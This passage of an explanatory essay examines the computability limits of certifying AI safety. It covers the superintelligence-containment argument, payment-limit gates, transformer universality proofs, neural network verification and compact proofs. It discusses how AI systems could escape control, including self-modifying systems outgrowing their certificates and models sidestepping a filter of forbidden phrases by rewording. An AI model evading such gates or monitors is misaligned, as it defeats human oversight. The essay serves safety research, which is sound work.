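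Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate, trusted system cannot reason at a human level. Under their strict definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it misses even one problem that a person can provably solve. The person's advantage here is the extra assumption that A is accurate. A second verifier that started from the same assumption could also certify this program.

### One universal system and all its prompts

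Even a single program presents infinitely many cases if we ask about every possible input. Let U be a fixed universal system, such as a Python interpreter, that can make payments. For any program M and input w, we can use the earlier construction for payment programs as a prompt, so that U runs M on w with M's own payments blocked, then pays 150 pounds. U pays if and only if M halts on w, so a procedure that predicted, for every prompt, whether U would pay 150 pounds would solve the halting problem.

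The single claim "U never pays more than 100 pounds on any prompt" is false, because a prompt can instruct U to pay 150 pounds. Anyone can refute the claim by typing that prompt. Similarly, if a bare interpreter can carry out a harmful action, the claim that it never does so on any prompt is false. But no procedure can sort all prompts into those that lead U to make a payment of more than 100 pounds and those that don't.

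The answer changes if every payment from U must pass through a gate that blocks any payment over 100 pounds. The combined system never makes a larger payment, whatever program the prompt contains. It is still universal, and no procedure can predict for every prompt whether it will pay 80 pounds. An assessor can be certain that the limit holds for all inputs, even though the system's behaviour is unpredictable in other respects.

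### The argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied computability theory to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when running R on D would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that correctly predicts, for every R and D, whether humans would be harmed.

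To show that no such procedure exists, they use the same construction as for U but replace the payment with a harmful action. Their program, HaltHarm, takes as input a machine to simulate and that machine's input. They assume that a superintelligent program could simulate any machine, could receive a description of any machine as input, and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

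After popular accounts presented the article as proof that safe AI is impossible, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that engineers work with particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. According to CSER, writing a program that is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort".

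This distinction alone does not answer the article, because HaltHarm is one particular program and its behaviour, like U's, is still undecidable as its input varies. CSER acknowledges that the article avoids the simplest form of the objection by assuming a machine that can run arbitrary programs. It replies that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

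That reply works for systems built that way, but many AI agents are built differently. A coding agent writes programs and runs them, and users can put their own programs in the prompt. If we ignore limits on time and memory, Alfonseca and colleagues are right that no procedure can predict what such an agent will do on every prompt.

We may still be able to prevent the agent from doing harm. The article's definition requires a control strategy to allow every harmless run as well as stop every harmful one. If the strategy may also stop harmless runs, we could leave the machine switched off. A gate is more useful because it lets the agent run and can refuse a payment when the agent attempts it, without having predicted the attempt. Alfonseca and colleagues write that we must accept at best an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all the errors could be harmless actions that the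 control refuses. It is much harder to determine whether anyone could identify every action through which a superintelligence might harm people and put a gate on each, and computability theory does not answer that question.

The article also dismisses formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs. It argues that formal verification covers only restricted classes of programs, while developers would write a superintelligence in a language that can express any program. But programs in such languages can be simple, such as insertion sort in Python. CSER is right that the theorem leaves room for proofs about particular systems, but also concedes that real AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

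Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They apply Rice's theorem to any property that some programs have and others lack, without requiring the property to be extensional. The theorem is false when stated that broadly, since some programs have fewer than 100 lines and others don't, and this is easy to check. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes this use of the theorem. He finds that it cannot in general settle whether traits such as intelligence or morality are decidable for arbitrary machines.

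### Two papers on the limits of certification

In *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, Buono (2026) argues that certifying even one program can be impossible if the result would spread to many others. His main example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Nobody knows whether a program can solve SAT in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. A program that did so would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check in polynomial time.

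Buono argues that a proof that some program x solves SAT in polynomial time would act as an "implicit decider" for a property of a whole class of programs, which Rice's theorem rules out. He exempts the sorting method quicksort because a proof about its running time applies only to other versions of quicksort.

The appeal to Rice's theorem fails because only a procedure that returns the right verdict on every program, given its text, would contradict the theorem. A proof about x would establish that fast methods exist for all problems in NP, but it would not show whether another program y solves SAT. Mathematicians have also drawn conclusions about whole classes of problems from a single method. Buono accepts one such result as unaffected, the theorem that every problem solvable with polynomial memory has an interactive proof. The standard proof constructs an interactive proof for one problem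 to which all the others reduce, then extends it to the whole class.

Buono also requires a verification procedure to be "uniform", meaning that it can be applied to any input program. Rice's theorem does rule out such a procedure if it must also decide a nontrivial extensional property correctly for every program. But this is the original theorem about all programs, and it doesn't prevent a proof about one of them.

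In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that verifying one fixed, finite system at one moment is possible in principle, though it may take far too long. His impossibility results for unchanging systems concern a verifier that must handle every program, or every finite hardware configuration. For the finite case he relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures.

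His main concern is a system that rewrites itself. He models self-modification as a computable rule that turns the text of one version into the text of the next. He argues that no algorithm can determine from the certified safety of the current version whether safety will survive the next change. His proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of remaining safe under the rule. The result is plausible as a claim about all systems, because the next version could be a program that misbehaves exactly when some machine M halts. It also gives assessors a useful warning that a certificate for the current version does not cover the next one unless it also covers how the system changes.

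A system can have a lasting certificate even if it never stops changing what it computes, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion. For example, suppose version k of a program returns 1 on inputs smaller than k and 0 on all others, and each version replaces itself with the next. Every version computes a different function and the changes never end, but we can see at once that no version returns more than 100. Similarly, a refund agent could rewrite its reply-writing code every night and still keep to its payment limit, provided it can't modify or bypass the limit check.

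He describes protective measures of this kind as sacrifices, some of which give up generality in how the system may change itself. That is fair, but it means that his conclusion applies to systems that may rewrite themselves without restriction, and many systems that keep learning do not have that freedom. He also argues that adding a supervisor cannot help, since any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be general. A supervisor may well need general abilities to predict everything the system might do, but a limit check only has to compare two numbers.

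### When a language model is universal

The results about U apply to a language model only if the model is universal. Several papers prove that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can be universal under certain assumptions. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) gives an early proof. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists three assumptions behind it: the network calculates with unlimited precision, it receives information about each token's position, and it uses "hard" attention, which considers only the earlier tokens that score highest. But models in use round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer and spread their attention over all earlier tokens.

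Later proofs relax these assumptions. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the network's size and precision fixed, but lets it write as much intermediate text as it needs before it answers. The context window, the text the network can read at once, must grow with the memory the computation requires. Brösamle and Eckstein use ordinary attention and low precision in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Their networks can simulate any given machine for up to a chosen number of steps, with depth and width that grow with the logarithm of that number. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

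The result in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) is closer to the argument about U. The paper proves that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. As with U, the system stays fixed and the prompt supplies the program.

These proofs construct weights for the purpose. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead tested an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They used a *Lag system*, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each matching two symbols, can simulate a universal machine. They then found a single system prompt (a standing instruction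 placed before the rest of the text) under which Gemini applied every rule correctly.

Schuurmans and colleagues had to change how a language model generates text. Usually the window contains the most recent tokens, and the model continues from them. They instead had the model read from the front of a long string and write at its far end, so the string could serve as memory beyond the window. Some rules also have to write two symbols, because if every rule deleted one symbol and wrote one, the string could never grow and the system's memory would be limited to the length of its input. Finally, the model has to be deterministic, so they always took the most probable token and fixed any random seeds.

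Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a system prompt under which a Llama 4 model applied all of them correctly. This finite test supports a claim about infinitely many inputs because the model receives only two symbols of the string at a time, so the 1,857 checks cover every case that can arise in a string of any length. If the model always responds to the same input in the same way, the checks establish its behaviour on every valid string. An ordinary test of a language model does not generalize like this, because the model's reply may depend on the whole prompt.

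Lewandowski and colleagues also obtained universal computation from untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a code that translated the Lag system's symbols into and out of a form the network handled correctly. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not make it universal. This weakens the link that Alfonseca and colleagues draw between universality and superintelligence, since even an untrained network can simulate any machine under these assumptions. How dangerous a system is depends on which harmful actions it can take and how likely it is to take them.

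Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no standard transformer of fixed size and precision can correctly answer every arithmetic problem, whatever its length, even with unlimited intermediate text. As inputs get longer, rounding eventually makes the position signals repeat and turns small attention weights into zeros. For instance, a sum of 1s has a different answer for every length, and the network eventually gets some of them wrong.

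Unlimited precision does not fully solve this problem. Qiao and colleagues show that, in a network with L layers, changing any one token except the last in a text of n tokens changes the network's output by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Changing one digit in a very long calculation therefore barely affects the scores for possible next tokens, though it may change the correct answer. No such network can get all such calculations right while always scoring its chosen token above the alternatives by a fixed margin.

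They also prove that a transformer becomes universal as part of an agent with a separate memory, simple tools and a loop that calls the network. The table compares what these universality proofs keep fixed with what they allow to grow.

| Source | What stays fixed | What grows with the computation |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* | The network's size | The precision of its numbers and the text |
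| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | The network's size and precision | The context window and the text |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Precision, very nearly | The network's depth and width, and the text |
| Schuurmans and colleagues; Lewandowski and colleagues | The network, its precision and its window | The string outside the window |
| Qiao and colleagues | The agent's networks and their precision | The agent's memory |

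In every case something must grow without limit, as with any universal system. Whether the refund agent is universal depends mainly on whether it can run code and store the results. If it can, it is universal in the same sense as a laptop, up to the limits of its storage and running time.

### Finite systems and the cost of a correct answer

A deployed model accepts only finitely many prompts. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, prompts of exactly 100 tokens. If we fix the sampling seed and the maximum reply length, and can check each reply mechanically, then any claim about the text of the model's replies to these prompts is decidable, because we could run the model on every prompt and check the replies. But a computer that tested a billion billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

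The same is true of programs with limited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no further input and takes more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. We can therefore find out whether it ever makes a forbidden payment by running it for 2ᵐ steps. With only 300 bits of memory, this could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

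A cleverer method than running everything might exist. Pérez-Acle's third theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* limits how much faster it could be if it must be right about every program. Suppose each program may run for at most T steps, and the question is whether it performs a forbidden action within that time. This is decidable for any T, since we can run the program for T steps. Now suppose a checker D always stops and gives the right verdict for every program and every T. We can write a program d that does the following:

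1. Run D on d's own text and the number T, without doing anything visible.
2. If D's verdict is "permitted", perform the forbidden action. Otherwise, do nothing.

If D's verdict on d is "forbidden", d does nothing, so the verdict is wrong. Since D is always right, its verdict must be "permitted". But d then performs the forbidden action, and "permitted" is correct only if this happens after step T. D must therefore take so long to check d that step T passes before d acts.

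To put a number on this, suppose d can simulate D at a constant slowdown c. Let t be the number of steps D takes to judge d, and let ℓ be the length of D's input. The simulation takes at most c(t + ℓ) steps, and a few more steps c₀ cover the rest of d's work. D can be right only if

c(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀.

The length ℓ is small because d needs to contain only the digits of T and a fixed amount of code. For a limit of a trillion steps, T has 13 digits. If the slowdown is a factor of ten, D needs about 100 billion steps on this short program. In general, D's running time on d grows in proportion to T, while the length of d grows only with the logarithm of T.

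In the worst case, a pre-execution check that is always correct cannot be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle tested several checkers, each against a program written to defeat it. For every time limit T he tried, the checker that used all of T was right and every faster checker was wrong.

By a related argument, a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use more than m bits, minus an allowance that depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise one of those programs could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicted. This partly supports Gumbau Mezquita's point about supervisors, but only for a supervisor that must predict every program correctly. A gate that inspects each payment makes no such prediction and can be far smaller than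 the agent it controls.

The time limit theorem also applies to a single universal system, because d can be a prompt. If an agent has a code interpreter that can run the checker efficiently, no method that is right about every prompt can predict what the agent does within T steps much faster than running the agent. This matters less for a language model without tools, which would have to simulate the checker symbol by symbol in its own text and might reach its maximum reply length long before finishing.

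A check can be much faster if it is allowed to leave some programs undecided. For example, the time needed to scan a program's text for a forbidden instruction depends on the program's length, not on T. Such a scan would not approve d, because d's text contains the instruction.

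## Proving what a chosen program or network will do

A proof can establish what one program does on every input, even when there are infinitely many, because it is based on the steps in the program's text instead of on trying inputs one at a time.

### A proof for one refund program

Suppose each refund request lists the prices of the returned items in whole pounds, and the shop wants to pay no more than 100 pounds in total on any request. The payment program works as follows:

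1. Set a variable called *paid* to 0.
2. Take the next item. If *paid* plus its price is at most 100, pay the price and add it to *paid*. Otherwise, pay nothing for this item.
3. Repeat step 2 until no items are left.

The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after each pass through it. Here the invariant is "*paid* equals the total paid so far on this request, and it is at most 100". Before the first pass, the program has paid nothing and *paid* is 0, so the invariant is true. Suppose it is true at the start of some pass. If the program skips the item, nothing changes. If it pays for the item, the total and *paid* both grow by the item's price, and the program has already checked that the new value is at most 100. The invariant is therefore true after every pass, so the total never exceeds 100 pounds, however long the list is.

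The conclusion is extensional, but the invariant is intensional because it describes a variable inside the program. Another program could make the same payments using, instead of *paid*, a variable called *left* that starts at 100 and goes down. Its proof would need a different invariant. But if we know that the two programs always make the same payments, the first proof establishes the limit for both. Rice's theorem does not rule out this proof, since it is about one program.

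The proof assumes the computer adds whole numbers correctly. In Java, the standard type for whole numbers goes up to 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If *paid* is 90 and the next item costs 2,147,483,600, the computed sum is −2,147,483,606. This is less than 100, so the program pays over two billion pounds. A proof about the Java program must either use Java's arithmetic or show that prices never get that large.

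### Checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker can test each statement in turn and always finishes, so it is decidable whether a given list proves that the program keeps to the limit. Whether such a proof exists is in general only confirmable, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if there isn't one.

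An assessor can therefore accept a proof from a source they don't trust, such as the developer or an AI system, as long as they trust the checker. In *proof-carrying code*, for example, a program comes with a proof of its safety, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

Programs that solve the satisfiability problem (SAT) use the same division of labour. If a solver reports that an assignment makes a formula true, anyone can check the assignment, but if it reports that no assignment does, it needs to supply a proof. In the parallel track of the 2026 SAT Competition, a solver from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), solved 300 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while the runner-up solved 282. KIT also entered a version that checked proofs as it ran. This version gave very high confidence in the results it obtained. It performed much worse overall,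 though it also used a different underlying solver.

### Automatic analysis and false alarms

Finding a good invariant can take skill. *Abstract interpretation*, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, finds simple invariants automatically by running a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. One common description is a range. If *a* lies between 0 and 10 and *b* lies between 5 and 20, then *a* + *b* lies between 5 and 30. For a loop, the analyser repeats the calculation until the ranges stop growing. If a range keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with a much wider one, such as "any number", so that the analysis always ends.

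This analysis is sound because every value that a variable can take lies within the calculated range. But the range may also include values that never occur. Suppose a program splits a 100-pound refund between a card payment and a voucher. The card payment can be anything from 0 to 100 pounds, and the voucher covers the rest, so it also lies between 0 and 100. When the analyser adds the two ranges, it gets a total between 0 and 200 and reports that the program may break the limit. This is a false alarm, since the total is always 100.

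The analyser raises the alarm because it keeps a separate range for each variable and does not record how the variables are related. A more detailed analysis could record that the two amounts add up to 100, but it would take longer and would still raise false alarms on other programs. Baldan and colleagues proved that this is true of any sound checker that always stops.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness, and testing every input to a finite system gives up tractability. How much an assessor loses by giving up completeness depends on the programs and the rule. In one experiment for *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. His sound methods certified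 98.2 per cent of them as safe, but certified compliance with the confidentiality rule for only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct answer he could establish.

Cruder methods reject a larger share of safe programs as the programs grow. Pérez-Acle also studied every possible machine with three, four or five states and approved only those that did not contain the forbidden action at all. This test accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Exact answers are available for such small machines, so the wrong rejections come from the crudeness of the test.

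### What a gatekeeper has to admit

A gatekeeper can do its job without recognising every safe program if it only has to admit some of them. Pérez-Acle's fourth theorem makes this precise. Let P be the set of permitted programs and let O be the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, all of which are permitted. The gatekeeper needs a set A of programs to admit such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

In words, A must contain everything in O and nothing forbidden. Programs that are permitted but not obligatory can fall on either side.

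By the theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting forever instead of rejecting it, a confirmable set is enough. This holds because the programs that a working gatekeeper admits form such a set, and anyone who has such a set can build a gatekeeper by running the procedure that decides or confirms membership.

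If O equals P, A must also equal P, and the gatekeeper faces the original impossible task. The theorem therefore helps only when someone can specify a smaller set of programs that the gatekeeper must accept. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these programs from their text, and all of them obey the prohibition, the confidentiality rule and the duty to respond.

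A shop could similarly provide a template for refund programs, with blanks for the limit and the wording of the reply. Once someone has proved that every program made from the template obeys the rules, the gatekeeper only has to check that a submitted program fits the template. An AI system that writes code for the shop would have to keep to the template, but if the gatekeeper rejected a program that obeys the rules, the system would only have to rewrite it.

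The template must make membership decidable. Being able to list every program in a set does not guarantee this, because a program that has not yet appeared may appear later. Attaching a record of how each program was built can solve the problem, since the gatekeeper can check the record.

Linux uses a gatekeeper of this kind for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, and it rejects some safe ones. Developers tolerate this because they can usually rewrite an extension until the verifier accepts it.

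### Building AI systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI systems in advance so that questions about them become decidable. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They then consider models that always halt and take inputs of exactly *L* bits. Such a model has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a verifier can try them all. They call this verification problem decidable but intractable.

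They call a model aligned if a *judge function* returns true for every input and the model's output on it. The judge is a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They assume that somebody has already written a judge that captures what people want. Finding such a function is the problem of *outer alignment*, which they set aside. Their results concern *inner alignment*, which they use to mean whether the model satisfies the given judge.

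They also describe an easier way to guarantee alignment in this sense. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any output that fails with a fixed one that passes. The combined system's output then passes the judge's check on every input, and the proof does not depend on what the model does, provided that the model and the judge always stop. If the judge only checks that a payment is at most 100 pounds, this is the refund agent's limit check. The system may not be very useful, since it would always return the replacement if the model's outputs always failed.

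Agents complicate this because they call a model repeatedly. An agent may run forever even if each call stops, and a judge that examines one output at a time can approve two payments of 60 pounds that together exceed a limit on the total. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. The counter guarantees that the system stops, but the utility function does so only if the system maximises it. Whether a trained system pursues its intended objective is the inner alignment problem again.

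Melo and colleagues overstate what halting achieves when they write that making it decidable also makes other non-trivial properties decidable. Even for programs that always stop, if inputs can be of any length, no procedure can decide in general whether a program always returns 0. Exhaustive checking is possible because the input length is fixed. Melo and colleagues recognise that the check must also be feasible, and suggest designing for something like 2⁸⁰ cases instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They also say that being able to decide whether a system is aligned is only a starting point, because it may turn out to be misaligned.

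### Bounding a neural network's outputs

Neural network verifiers usually prove a bound on the outputs over a whole region of inputs, which can be much more efficient than trying every input. For an image classifier, a verifier might prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value.

Many of these networks use an operation called a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For example, a network might take one input *x* between −1 and 1, compute ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and add the results. Its output is the absolute value of *x*, which is never more than 1. Range analysis finds that each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1, so it can only show that the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

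Splitting the region at *x* = 0 solves the problem. When *x* is at least 0, the second ReLU returns 0, and when *x* is below 0, the first ReLU returns 0. In both cases the output is at most 1. Verifiers use this method, called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds for a region and, if the bounds are too loose, split the region into smaller parts and calculate bounds for each.

The problem is decidable for ReLU networks of this kind if the region and the claim consist of linear inequalities and the arithmetic is exact. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so a network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns of behaviour. Within one pattern the network is linear, so standard methods can determine whether any input in the region breaks the claim. But the number of patterns can double with each extra ReLU, so checking them all soon becomes infeasible.

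Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input violates such a claim is *NP-complete*. The problem is in NP, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The same is true of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and we can turn a SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input *x* between 0 and 1. The quantity *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1, which we read as false or true. For each clause "*a* or *b* or *c*", the quantity 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is then 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. To negate a variable, we use 1 − *x*. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes the first quantity 0 for every variable and the second quantity 1 for every clause.

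Real networks are often easier to verify than this worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 verification tools. Each problem consisted of a network, a claim about it and a time limit, and a tool could run out of time without settling the claim. The table shows some of the problems.

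| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Safety conditions on an aircraft collision-avoidance network |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to an image leave its label the same |
| Collins RUL CNN | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Predictions of a component's remaining life stay within bounds |
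| Image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Changes to some or all pixel values leave the label the same |

A network's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers can vary, and its specifications confine them to small ranges. The vision transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers are harder to bound. They were reduced to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

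For each transformer, the tools had 100 seconds per image to prove that changing any number of its 3,072 colour values by up to 1/255 each would not alter the label. Digital images usually store 256 levels for each value, so a single proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, images, far too many to test individually. But a proof for one photograph of a cat gives no guarantee for a photograph of another cat. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than any of these networks, and a proof about small changes to one prompt would cover very little of what users might type.

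The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds, which preserve some of the relationships between neurons' values that plain ranges lose. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. If tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input that produced it, so that the organisers could run that input through the network.

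Rounding complicates even this check. Many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and different software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary can violate a claim on one system and satisfy it on another. The 2026 rules fixed the software used for checking. They accepted near misses of up to 0.0001 but did not count them as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. An assessor who relies on such a proof must check whether it covers the rounding on the computer that will run the network, just as a proof about the Java refund program must cover Java's arithmetic.

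### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

Branch and bound needs little knowledge of the method a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a trained network's weights produce its outputs. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

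The simplest proof is to run a model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. This method would quickly become impossible with longer sequences or more possible numbers.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models solved the task. The attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the one just below it, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The positions of the numbers hardly matter, since average accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

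This suggested a shorter proof that checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other). It uses the worst results among these to bound the results on the remaining sequences. Further proofs replaced more of the calculation with simple approximations based on the mechanism.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
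| Try every sequence | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The guarantees weaken even though the models are as accurate as before.

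A wrong explanation of the mechanism cannot produce a false guarantee. Each proof combines a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that, for every model of the same architecture, this number is no higher than that model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong for a particular model, the calculation returns a low number, perhaps close to zero. An assessor can therefore use an intensional explanation to help prove an extensional claim without trusting the explanation.

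The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Any explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In a network with many parts, the allowances can add up until the proof guarantees nothing. The voucher program's false alarm had a similar cause, since the analyser allowed for a combination of amounts that never occurs.

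Later research used the method to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on the network's performance. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. The paper also cites compact-proof papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. This way of testing explanations is useful, but the evidence in Gross and colleagues' paper comes from one-layer models trained on a toy task, so it does not show that anyone can produce a compact proof for a large language model.

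### Estimating behaviour without running the network

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accept estimates in place of proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of them, describes a plan to use a model's weights and a description of its inputs to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. The estimate would not depend on anyone having seen the model fail. Developers would then train the model to make the estimated risk small.

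The researchers want *mechanistic* estimates, which are made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. They say in the post that they have no exact definition of the term, but they give an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score 1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are similar. For a mechanistic estimate, we might instead assume that the unchecked scores average 0 and have no connection with the checked ones. The estimated total is then 40, and dividing it by 2³⁰ gives an average of about 0.00000004.

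For neural networks, the researchers have an algorithm that calculates the *cumulants* of a normal distribution of inputs, which include its mean and variance. It uses these to approximate the cumulants of the first layer's outputs, then those of the second layer, and so on. According to the post, this estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of network, more efficiently than sampling. The claim is about error averaged over random weights, so it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular trained network.

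ARC's *Matching Sampling Principle*, in its average-case form, is the conjecture that for every architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random instances. Trained weights have structure that random weights lack, and the researchers hope to detect this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as advice. They do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. They want to watch training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would not help find their structure.

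An assessor could not use such an estimate to certify that the model never fails. The method relies on unproven assumptions, such as that certain quantities are independent, and the estimate can be badly wrong if they are false. The method could still be valuable for failures too rare to appear in any feasible sample, if researchers can make it reliable for trained models.

### What the certificate says

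A certificate for the refund program might read: "For every finite list of prices in whole pounds, the program with this hash pays at most 100 pounds in total, provided that its additions are exact and that it can pay only in step 2." The first phrase specifies the inputs covered, the hash identifies the program, and the conditions are the proof's assumptions about the computer and the payment system. If a second program can issue refunds for the same request, the customer may receive more than 100 pounds even though the certificate is correct.

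Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the requirements would make the system safe in its environment. Verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation depends on people identifying the hazards and describing the environment correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about the environment as often the most error-prone part of the process. They write that requirements concern "what the system will do, not how it will do it", which makes requirements mostly extensional.

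AI systems can now write specifications as well as proofs. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, discusses a system that uses the proof assistant Lean to check a language model's reasoning. The model also writes the statements to be proved, so if it leaves out a case, Lean may confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement. The assessor must therefore read the specification even when a machine has checked the proof.

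The specification needs a formal definition of "harmless", and no accepted one exists. Melo and colleagues assume one in their judge function, and the post about ARC calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of its agenda. A developer could define a harmless reply as one that contains none of 10,000 forbidden phrases, and a simple filter would make this provable for every prompt. The proof would be valid, but the model could still give dangerous instructions in other words.

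## What testing shows about a model's behaviour

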